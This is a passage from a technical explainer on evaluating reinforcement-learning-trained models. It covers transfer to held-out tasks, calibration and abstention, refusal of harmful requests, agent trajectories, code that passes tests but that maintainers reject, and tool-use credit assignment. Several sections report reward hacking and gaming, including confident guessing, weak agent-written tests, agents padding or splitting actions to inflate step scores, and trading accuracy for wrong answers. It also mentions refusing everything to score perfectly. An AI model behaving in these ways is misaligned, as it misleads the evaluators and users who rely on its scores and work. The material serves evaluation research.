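Since distance from the training task matters so much, an evaluator should choose held-out tasks to cover a range of distances. For a model trained on mathematics problems, the range might look like this:

| Distance | What changes | Example | Likely result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very near | Wording or rules | The same problems with new instructions or a changed convention | Most of the gain remains |
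| Near | Subject, but not the style of reasoning | Programming, physics problems | A smaller gain |
| Far | Subject and style of reasoning | Questions about contracts, diagnoses or company accounts | No gain, or a small loss |
| Ordinary use | Nearly everything | Summaries, conversation, following instructions | Little change, with occasional losses |

The last column gives rough expectations based on the studies above. Labels such as "science" are a poor guide to a task's distance from the training problems, because one science question may need a calculation and another only a remembered fact. A better guide is to read twenty solutions from each task and note whether they use the same steps, kind of answer and background knowledge as the training problems. Using three or more tests at each distance keeps one unusual benchmark from deciding the result.

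The evaluator should settle this list, the prompts and the marking method before training starts, then run each test on the starting model. If the model scores below chance, the marking or the prompt needs repair, because almost any training will otherwise produce a large and meaningless gain. If the model already scores near 100%, the test can reveal losses but not gains.

Two control models make the results easier to interpret. One is the control trained on a reward for format alone, whose gains on the held-out tasks do not come from better mathematics. The other is trained to imitate correct solutions, using as many examples as the reinforcement-learning run generated attempts and making several passes through them. Without this second control, the evaluator can show that a gain extended to other tasks but not that reinforcement learning caused it.

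Recording the KL divergence between the old and new models on the prompts of every held-out task also takes little extra work. This needs no correct answers, so it can cover ungraded requests from real users. A large shift on a kind of request that no benchmark covers is a good reason to write a new test.

### Reading a mixed result

Suppose the mathematics model gains 12 points on new mathematics problems and 5 on programming, but loses 3 on GPQA and 9 on following instructions. Averaging the last three gives a loss of about 2 points, which hides both the gain in programming and the size of the loss in following instructions.

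The loss on GPQA may be due to chance. The benchmark's hardest and most widely used version has 198 questions. If 15% of the answers switch between right and wrong at random, the typical error in the score difference is about 2.8 points. Running many tests also makes a chance result more likely. With twelve tests of skills that didn't change, each at the usual 5% level, there is a 46% chance that at least one will show a significant change. The evaluator should repeat a surprising result on fresh questions before trying to explain it.

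The 9-point loss on following instructions is too large to dismiss if the test has several hundred items. Reading about fifty of the answers that went from right to wrong would help identify the cause. If their content is right but their format is wrong, the fault is in presentation. If adding a worked example to the prompt restores the correct answers, the model still has the skill but no longer uses it without an example. Earlier studies that Chen, Razin and colleagues cite found that a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining can often bring back a skill that seemed lost. If neither helps, the model is more likely to have lost the ability.

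The 5-point gain on programming needs the same scrutiny. If the model with the format reward gained 4 points, better reasoning would account for only about one point. A gain is also suspicious if it is larger on skills further from the training task. In Hu and colleagues' survey of open models, those trained on code gained 9.5 points on code and 15.4 on mathematics. The larger gain may be due more to low starting scores in mathematics than to what the models learned from code.

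Testing earlier versions of the model can help in deciding what to do. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between gains inside and outside the training domain widened during reinforcement learning and then levelled off, so an earlier version may have most of the gain in mathematics with less damage to other skills. For a supervised control, a later version can be better, because Ren and colleagues' models recovered only with longer training. Testing each model at only one point in training could therefore reverse the comparison between them.

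## Checking calibration, admission of ignorance and refusals

Most accuracy tests and most checkable rewards count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a model can become more accurate in many subjects while becoming less likely to admit that it can't answer.

### Why a binary reward favours guessing

If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a model with a 20% chance of solving a problem averages 0.2 by attempting it and 0 by saying "I don't know". Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance whenever the model has any chance of being right.

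GRPO updates the model based on this difference. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which five are guesses (one of them right) and three are "I don't know". The right guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven answers get −0.38 each. The guesses average +0.23, so training makes the model guess more often and admit ignorance less often.

If a wrong answer costs 1 point, a guess at 20% confidence earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and declining becomes the better choice. In general, with a penalty of $\lambda$ for a wrong answer and 0 for declining, answering pays only if the chance of being right, $p$, satisfies

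$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 0.25 puts the threshold at 20%, a penalty of 1 at 50% and a penalty of 3 at 75%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep producing plausible falsehoods because both training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. In a talk with the same title, Vempala (2025) proposed scoring right answers +1, expressions of uncertainty 0 and errors below zero.

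### Unanswerable questions after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning affects how often a model declines to answer. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, instructing them to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. They then tested them on three sets of unanswerable questions: word problems with missing or contradictory information, competition problems that another model had made unsolvable, and factual questions such as where all aliens live. All four models declined less often on all three sets after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of the word problems before training and 8% after.

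Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixture.

| | Declines unanswerable word problems | Declines unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
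| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

The mixture lowered accuracy on the other four mathematics tests by at most 5 points. The smallest model hardly changed with 10% unanswerable problems in the mixture and needed about 30%.

The test of transfer to factual questions used only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. The mathematics scores show that the models still answered solvable mathematics problems, but there is no such check for factual questions. A score of 99% could therefore mean that the model had stopped answering factual questions altogether.

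In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on a much wider range of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the owner hasn't stated the dog's weight. The benchmark's 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones. A smaller model judges whether each response declines to give a definite answer, and its judgments agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

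Their best-known result is that training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. That figure comes from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were made from. Both learnt to reason by imitating another model's written reasoning, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and then training on pairs of better and worse answers mostly improved its abstention, but the RLVR stage that followed made it worse.

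In some cases the reasoning models seemed to detect the problem, since their reasoning contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models detect internally that a problem is unsolvable, but that their answers don't state this. This suggests that training may have changed the models' answers more than their ability to detect such problems. If so, the fault should be easier to repair. Kirichenko and colleagues did increase abstention with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question), though they doubt that it fixes the underlying reasoning.

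### Current models

The problem persists in 2026, but models now differ widely. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues gave eight current models 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers (*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, 2026). Every question included the option "I abstain from answering" and came in two versions, one with the right answer among the choices and one with a wrong answer in its place. The table shows four of the models, and its last column is calculated from the published rates.

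| | Abstains, right answer present | Abstains, right answer removed | Accuracy when it answers, right answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | about 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | about 52% |

Wilcox and colleagues count abstaining as an error when the right answer is present. That is harsh on a model that doesn't know an obscure finding, and Astra's abstentions look well chosen, since it was nearly always right when it answered. But removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average across the eight models, and the rise was statistically significant for just two, Astra and Fable 5.1. Even Astra still answered 26% of the questions when every available answer was wrong, down from 37% when the right answer was present. No expert checked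 the questions, and the comparison can't show which part of each model's training is responsible.

Tests of factual recall suggest the same. AA-Omniscience rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, but doesn't penalise declining to answer. Its index runs from −100 to 100, where zero means as many right answers as wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and an index of 46. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or about two-thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index with 54, despite its lower accuracy of at most 66%. By the same calculation, it answered at most about 12% wrongly.

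### Measuring calibration

A model that gives an answer can still report how sure it is. It is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. A common measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

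$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ the total number.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It states 90% confidence in 60 of them and gets 42 right, which is 70%. It states 50% confidence in the other 40 and gets 20 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

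A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidences are useful. This model is right 62% of the time, so if it stated 62% for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but the confidences wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Evaluators therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.60 for the original confidences and would be 0.50, which is chance level, if the model always stated 62%.

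### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put calibration into the reward. Their method, RLCR, asks the model for an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and pays

$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used. At a 20% chance of being right, a model that claims certainty earns −0.6 on average, one that states zero confidence earns 0, and one that honestly states 20% earns 0.04. An honest model earns $p^2$ on average, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

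Some scoring rules for confidence lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0. A model trained on that reward could learn to give wrong answers on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. They tested the model on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets covering mathematics, science, common sense and trivia.

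| | Starting model | Reward for correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trained task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, trained task | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, other tasks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE, other tasks | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, other tasks | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, calibration improved on the trained task and got worse elsewhere, probably because the model's stated confidence was near 100% almost every time. Its ECE matches its error rate on both sets of tasks (37% and 46%), as it would if the stated confidence were always 100%. Accuracy rose on the trained task, which brought it closer to the stated confidence, but barely changed on the other tasks.

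RLCR's benefit extended only partly to other tasks. Its ECE there was 0.21, about half the starting model's but still seven times its ECE on the trained task. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, RLCR's ECE on other subjects was 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the starting model and 0.49 after ordinary training. A separate model, trained to predict whether the HotpotQA-trained model's answers were right, had nearly as good an ECE on other tasks, at 0.24, but was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Simply asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty helped much less, leaving its ECE at 0.39.

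Later papers pursue the same aim with different methods. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports better calibration without loss of accuracy in Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that, with both that method and RLCR, the stated confidences cluster on a few values that right and wrong answers share. It attributes this to having the model write its confidence as text, and trains a numerical readout instead. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses supervised training to attach low confidence to wrong answers without teaching the model to imitate those answers, and tests the result on 16 benchmarks in mathematics and other domains.

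### Rewarding a safe way out

If a model only reports calibrated confidence, someone else must decide when an answer is too uncertain to use. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to make that decision themselves. The reward is 1 for a success, 0 for an error, and $c$, a value between 0 and 1, for a safe fallback such as declining or undoing a change. Attempting a problem therefore has a higher expected reward than the fallback only when the chance of success is above $c$.

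The incentive is right, but ordinary policy-gradient training often fails to follow it. In a maze with an easy safe square and a hard goal, a fallback reward of 0.1 taught the agent never to use the safe square, and at 0.3 or more it soon did nothing else. An agent that rarely succeeds at first earns more by falling back, so it stops attempting the goal and has no successes left to reinforce. Arora and colleagues instead maximise

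$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success and error. Because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability nears zero, the pressure to succeed doesn't fade when successes become rare.

On recent AIME problems, a 4-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers on 79.1% of attempts when told to always answer and on 8.9% when told to be careful, while the share it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points. When told to be careful, it must have declined at least 73% of the time, and about a third of the answers it did give were still wrong. After training on mathematics alone, the model also abstained more on AbstentionBench when told to be more careful. Its F1 score there, which balances missed and unnecessary abstentions, rose from 0.47 at a low caution setting to 0.68 at the highest. The developer's own instruction-tuned model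 scored 0.59. Some of that rise may come from the prompt's wording, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt alone can increase abstention.

### Refusing harmful requests after reasoning training

A model that refuses a harmful request may know the answer. But training on solvable problems does not reward refusal, and in the imitation experiments by Ren and colleagues, reasoning training had already made models more compliant with harmful requests.

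Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) examined at which stage of training the damage occurs in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They tested OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from successive stages of two training programmes, one for ordinary instruction following (Instruct) and one for reasoning (Think). The table gives the percentage of final answers that helped with a harmful request, for each of two sets of requests.

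| | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Before either programme | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after imitation | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after imitation | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The reasoning version was less safe at both stages, but the two training programmes used different data, so reasoning may not be the cause. Reinforcement learning does not appear to be the main cause either. Between the two stages shown, both versions were trained on pairs of better and worse answers, which raised the unsafe rate. The reinforcement learning that followed lowered it again on SORRY-Bench.

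Applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model gave mixed results. On SORRY-Bench, training on instruction following cut the unsafe rate from 39.0% to 10.3%, training on code cut it to 25.7%, and training on mathematics lowered it slightly to 35.1%. Training on general tasks raised it to 55.7%.

Latif and colleagues also switched the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models on and off without changing their parameters. Reasoning before answering raised the share of unsafe final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points across all four model sizes, though the increase for the largest model (8 billion parameters) wasn't statistically significant. This comparison measures the effect of reasoning when a model is used, not the effect of training.

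### The highest training reward and the smallest improvement

The same study then tried to restore refusals in VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that gave unsafe responses to 15.4% of harmful requests, compared with 10.5% for the Qwen model it came from. All three methods used the same reward, based on Claude Opus 4.8's grades for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. During training, a system prompt also told the model to refuse harmful requests. The test omitted this prompt because people who download an open model may not use it.

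The first method was GRPO. The second, evolution strategies, makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the parameters, scores them, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. The third, ESPG, also pulls the model back towards its starting parameters.

| | Average training reward | Unsafe responses in the test | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 15.4% | 93.0% |
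| GRPO | 0.855 | 15.2% | 88.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 0.78–0.79 | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| ESPG | 0.78–0.79 | 9.9% | 92.5% |

GRPO earned the most reward in training and improved least on the held-out test. This doesn't show that GRPO is a worse method for safety, because each method had only one training run, and GRPO trained on 1,000 prompts while the others trained on 30. GRPO had failed to learn from smaller sets. Its prompts also differed from the others', and a high reward was easier to earn on them because VibeThinker had already handled 583 of the 800 harmful requests safely in a trial before training. The system prompt may have produced many of the other refusals, in which case they would disappear without it.

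ESPG's improvement is statistically clear for this one model, but Opus 4.8 graded responses in both training and testing, and Latif and colleagues had tried earlier versions on the same 200 test requests. The result would be more convincing if it held up with another judge and new requests.

The study also shows that refusal tests can easily mislead. Two tests that took one answer per request measured the GRPO model's change as +3.0 and −5.5 points, so the main test took eight answers per request. In the wider audit, VibeThinker-3B produced a final answer to only 64% of the AILuminate requests. Counting the missing answers as refusals would lower its unsafe rate from 18.3% to 11.7%, although the model had refused nothing. Wording matters even more. A small Qwen model complied with 13.1% of the SORRY-Bench requests as written and 91.5% when they were reworded in the most effective of the styles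 tested. The evaluation also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, because a model can get a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything.

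## Judging whole trajectories of agents, vehicles and robots

An agent, a self-driving car or a robot acts many times before anyone can tell whether the task succeeded, and many training rewards depend only on the result. Such a reward can rise while the individual steps get worse.

### How small errors add up

The formula for the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, $p^k$, also applies to the steps of a single task. If one wrong step spoils a 100-step task, an agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right completes 90% of such tasks. At 99.5% it completes 61%, and at 99% it completes 37%. The difference between 99.9% and 99.5% is large over a long task, but a test of single steps would need roughly 3,000 steps from each model to detect it reliably.

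Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes. If a step goes wrong with probability $e$ and the agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the chance of completing a task of $n$ steps becomes

$$\left[1 - e(1-r)\right]^n$$

Suppose training changes an agent as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 steps | 1 | 3 |
| Share of errors repaired | 50% | 90% |
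| Success on 100-step tasks | 61% | 74% |

The trained agent succeeds more often but makes three times as many mistakes. That is probably a good trade for a programmer's assistant working in a private copy of a project, but a bad one for an agent that sends payments or deletes records, because some mistakes do harm before the agent can repair them. A reward based on the final outcome is higher for the trained agent in both cases.

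The formula treats errors as independent, but they often aren't. A car that drifts towards the edge of its lane reaches positions that were rare in its training data, where its next decision is more likely to be wrong. This makes recovery harder, which the table doesn't account for.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the results of code tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change.

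Maintainers also disagree with each other, so METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The published gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

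The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 47 reviews, which gives it a margin of about 13 points either way. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap would still be large at either end of that range, at about 16 points if the true figure were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%.

Some of the rejected changes passed the tests but did not solve the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more of its test-passing changes to be functionally wrong. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

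METR also used both standards to estimate time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimated Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about 50 minutes by the tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

Across all five models, maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among the models that led the field when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR's estimates are therefore too uncertain to determine how much of a gain in test scores carries over to maintainers' acceptance.

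The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since METR reviewed finished products and had no copies from before that stage. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. On the other hand, the maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) did count poor test coverage as a fault, along with missing documentation, formatting problems and code that is hard to maintain. In that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests on 38% of tasks (±19 points). Those tasks were much larger, with human solutions averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the newer study.

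### What newer models and accepted code add

The newest model in METR's comparison dates from September 2025. Coding agents have improved a great deal since, but a stricter standard still makes a difference for later models. Snorkel AI (2026), a company that sells training data, reported in July that three leading models had tied on its Senior SWE-Bench. Each produced what the company calls a "tasteful" solution to 34.7% of the tasks on a single attempt. Models with the same score can behave quite differently. Each of the three solved 33 tasks, but only 13 tasks were solved by all three, and 55 were solved by at least one.

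Human acceptance is also an imperfect standard. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) compared 6,774 coding-agent changes accepted by popular projects with 5,044 human changes to the same projects over the same period. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of agent changes would. The two groups may have worked on different kinds of problem, which could explain part of the gap. For the agents' changes, the same agent made about 70% of the fixes, so agents did much of this extra work, though people may still have had to notice the faults and review the repairs.

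Some accepted changes never did what they were meant to. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 accepted changes that agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen met its standard for a real improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Of 28 changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so those tests couldn't show that the change worked.

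Agents often write weak tests. In *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), Banik examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained either weak explicit checks of the result or none. A test without such a check runs the code and passes unless something crashes. The number of tests an agent adds would therefore be a poor metric to reward.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests taken from a real project may accept only the solution its programmers chose, because they were written to check that solution. METR found little sign of this in its sample, where the tests wrongly rejected a valid solution to one of 27 problems. Still, a model trained on overly strict tests would learn to guess the original programmers' choices, a skill of little use elsewhere.

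Judgement may be harder to train than coding because no program can check it. METR's capability update of November 2026, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of tasks that leading models can complete kept growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with gains on checkable tasks carrying over only partly, though differences between the tasks could also explain them.

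To measure how a training run affected code quality, an evaluator should have maintainers review code changes the model wrote before and after the run, on the same problems. If maintainers accept 60% of test-passing changes from before training and 45% from after, training has made passing the tests a worse sign of good code. The share of all attempts that both pass and are acceptable may still have risen. If the pass rate rose from 40% to 60%, for example, that share rose from 24% to 27%.

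### How training can discourage tool use

Agents that use tools show a different problem, in which results improve while a skill that should produce them declines. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (November 2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models to solve mathematics problems with the help of code they could run. With ReTool, an earlier method for teaching this, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose during training, but it increasingly answered without running any code, which the reward alone would not have shown.

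Multi-turn GRPO, which gives every turn of a trajectory the same credit for the final answer, failed differently. A 3-billion-parameter model became more accurate at first, then became less accurate than a model trained without tools. It kept calling the tool about as often as before, but a growing share of its calls failed to run. Counting only successful calls, rather than all calls, would have revealed the problem.

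The study traces both the failures and the loss of accuracy to how credit is shared out. Suppose that a model makes four attempts at a problem. Three succeed in two turns, one to call the tool and one to answer. The fourth fails after five tool calls and an answer. Each call is 50 tokens long. This version of GRPO counts each attempt's reward once per turn, so half of the 12 turns belong to correct attempts, and the advantages are +1 for correct attempts and −1 for the wrong one. The total credit for tool-call tokens is

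$$3 \times 50 \times (+1) + 250 \times (-1) = -100$$

Every successful attempt used the tool, yet the overall update makes tool calls less likely. In general, the total is negative whenever wrong attempts contain more tool tokens per turn than correct ones. This is common because models tend to retry failed calls, which makes unsuccessful attempts longer. Even if the fourth attempt's last call had run perfectly, it would have received −1 like the rest.

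Averaging over tokens makes the imbalance worse because it gives longer attempts more weight. In the study, this weighting turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

The proposed remedy, TACA, raises the credit for tool calls just enough to keep the total from being negative, compares the rewards of attempts with and without tools on the same problem, and keeps retraining the model on tool calls from earlier correct attempts. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

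| | 1.5-billion model | 3-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, without tools | 21.0% | 31.6% |
| Starting model, prompted to use tools | 5.5% | 20.2% |
| GRPO without tools | 28.3% | 36.4% |
| ReTool | 28.6% | 36.8% |
| Multi-turn GRPO | 28.6% | 39.9% |
| TACA | 33.2% | 43.5% |

Here too, the measured gain depends on the baseline. ReTool appears to add 23 points to the smaller model when compared with the starting model prompted to use tools, but 0.3 when compared with a model trained for the same task without tools. Removing any one of TACA's three parts lowered the smaller model's score by 2.7 to 3.0 points, so all three seem to contribute.

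A decline in tool use isn't always a fault, since calling a tool wastes time if the model can do the arithmetic reliably itself. The decline matters when users will later ask for things that only a tool can provide, such as today's stock level or the sum of 10,000 entries. An evaluator can check for this by including tasks that are impossible without the tool, and by recording how often the model calls it and how many calls succeed.

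### Rewarding individual steps

These failures are a reason to score each step. Step scores can separate a good tool call in a failed attempt from the error that ruined the attempt, and they give the model something to learn from even when every attempt at a problem fails.

*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026), a technical report on a small model from a Chinese recruitment company, describes training that combined a reward for the outcome with rubric scores for single actions. The rubrics covered, for example, whether a tool call was correct and how much useful information a turn added. During training, the rate of action errors fell by about 20% relative to its starting level, while the score on a set of validation tasks rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0.

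The report gives no results for a matching run without the rubrics, so we can't attribute the five-point gain to them. Choosing the peak score also makes the gain look somewhat larger than it is, because a fluctuating score will sometimes be high by chance. The fall in action errors is even weaker evidence, because the rubrics penalised much the same errors. The rise in the task score is stronger evidence, because completing a task requires more than avoiding errors in individual actions.

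In an earlier stage of the same training, the developers gave the model a general reward for well-formed, relevant and properly finished answers. Its score on PinchBench, a test of agents, rose from 55.9% to 75.5%, and its average output shrank by over 40%. The developers attribute such gains largely to fewer loops and malformed outputs. But the share of attempts with formatting errors or excessive length fell only from 5.4% to 2.7%, which can directly account for at most 2.7 of the 19.6 points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps a reduction in rambling too mild to count as a failure.

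Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, also checked single steps, but to discourage reward hacking. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. The main reward required the shop's database to end up in the right state and the reply to contain the required information, and they added checks on individual tool calls. The share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 66.4% to 74.9%, though their main change was to generate new training tasks aimed at the agent's own failures.

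Scoring individual steps is also risky, because training will optimise those scores too. If an agent is rewarded for the share of its actions that are correct, and three out of four are, it can raise that share from 75% to 88% by adding four harmless lookups. If the reward instead subtracts a penalty for each error, the agent can improve its score by doing less. At an error rate of 5%, cutting 20 tool calls to 5 reduces the expected number of errors from 1 to 0.25 without making any call more reliable. An agent scored on whether each step returns useful information might learn to split one search into three.

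TACA's correction has a similar weakness. It prevents the total credit for tool calls from being negative even on problems where the calls were useless, and relies on the comparison with tool-free attempts to discourage useless calls. That comparison is impossible on problems the model never tries to answer without a tool.

A developer can limit these risks by keeping step rewards small relative to the outcome reward and by leaving some step measures out of the reward. If the rewarded measures improve and the others don't, the agent has probably learnt to satisfy the rubric. A control run with the outcome reward alone is the only direct way to find out whether the step scores helped.

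Developers can also use judgements about steps without turning them into a reward. When Nanbeige's developers trained their model to imitate successful trajectories, they removed the bad turns from the training signal but left them in the context of later turns. The model could then learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

### Traffic simulators trained on a realism score

Driving researchers can sometimes score a whole trajectory directly. Companies test self-driving software in simulators, where the other cars, cyclists and pedestrians need to behave like real ones. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition, gives a simulator about one second of a recorded street scene and has it generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. For each of ten measures, such as speed or distance to the nearest object, the scorer calculates how likely the real outcome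 was, given the spread of the 32 versions. The realism score is a weighted average of the results.

SMART-R1 (2025) fine-tunes a simulator on this score. The simulator predicts each road user's next movement as a token, much as a language model predicts the next word, so policy-gradient methods apply with little change. The simulator first learns to imitate recorded traffic, then trains with reinforcement learning on the realism score, and finally trains on imitation again. RLFTSim also uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune a simulator on a composite realism score.

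SMART-R1 ranked first in the competition when its developers submitted it, with a score of 0.7858. A supervised model of the same kind had scored 0.7846.

| | Weight | Supervised version | SMART-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion (speed, acceleration, turning) | 20% | 0.4931 | 0.4944 |
| Interaction (gaps, collisions) | 45% | 0.8106 | 0.8110 |
| Map (road edges, leaving the road, red lights) | 35% | 0.9177 | 0.9201 |
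| Realism score | | 0.7846 | 0.7858 |

About two-thirds of the gain came from the map measures. Road users' responses to each other, which matter most for testing a self-driving car, hardly changed.

The competition tests simulators on scenes they did not train on, so the gain does extend to new scenes. The score can't show whether traffic became more realistic in ways it doesn't measure. It is also calculated separately for each measure. A simulator could produce the right ranges of speeds and gaps between cars, but put the smallest gaps between the fastest cars. Each measure would score well, even though the traffic would be far more dangerous than real traffic.

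The average distance between the recorded paths and the closest simulated ones, which is not part of the reward, fell from about 1.31 metres to 1.29. This is some independent evidence, but the final round of imitation trains the model to follow recorded paths, so the improvement may not come from reinforcement learning. A more useful check would be to test several versions of a self-driving system in the simulator and see whether they rank in the same order as in tests on real roads.

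### The case for a simple driving reward

A composite score works better as a measure than as a reward if its parts conflict. CaRL (2025) argues this for training driving policies. Earlier methods often added up separate rewards for progress, lane position, direction and other qualities. CaRL found that PPO failed to optimise a popular reward of this kind when each update used more data, which limits how far training can scale.

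They replaced it with essentially one quantity, the share of the route that the car completes. A serious violation ends the attempt, and a lesser one reduces the reward for progress by a percentage. With this reward, larger updates improved the results. The trained policy beat other reinforcement-learning methods by a wide margin on a long-route benchmark in the CARLA simulator. With few changes, it also became the best learned method on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving.

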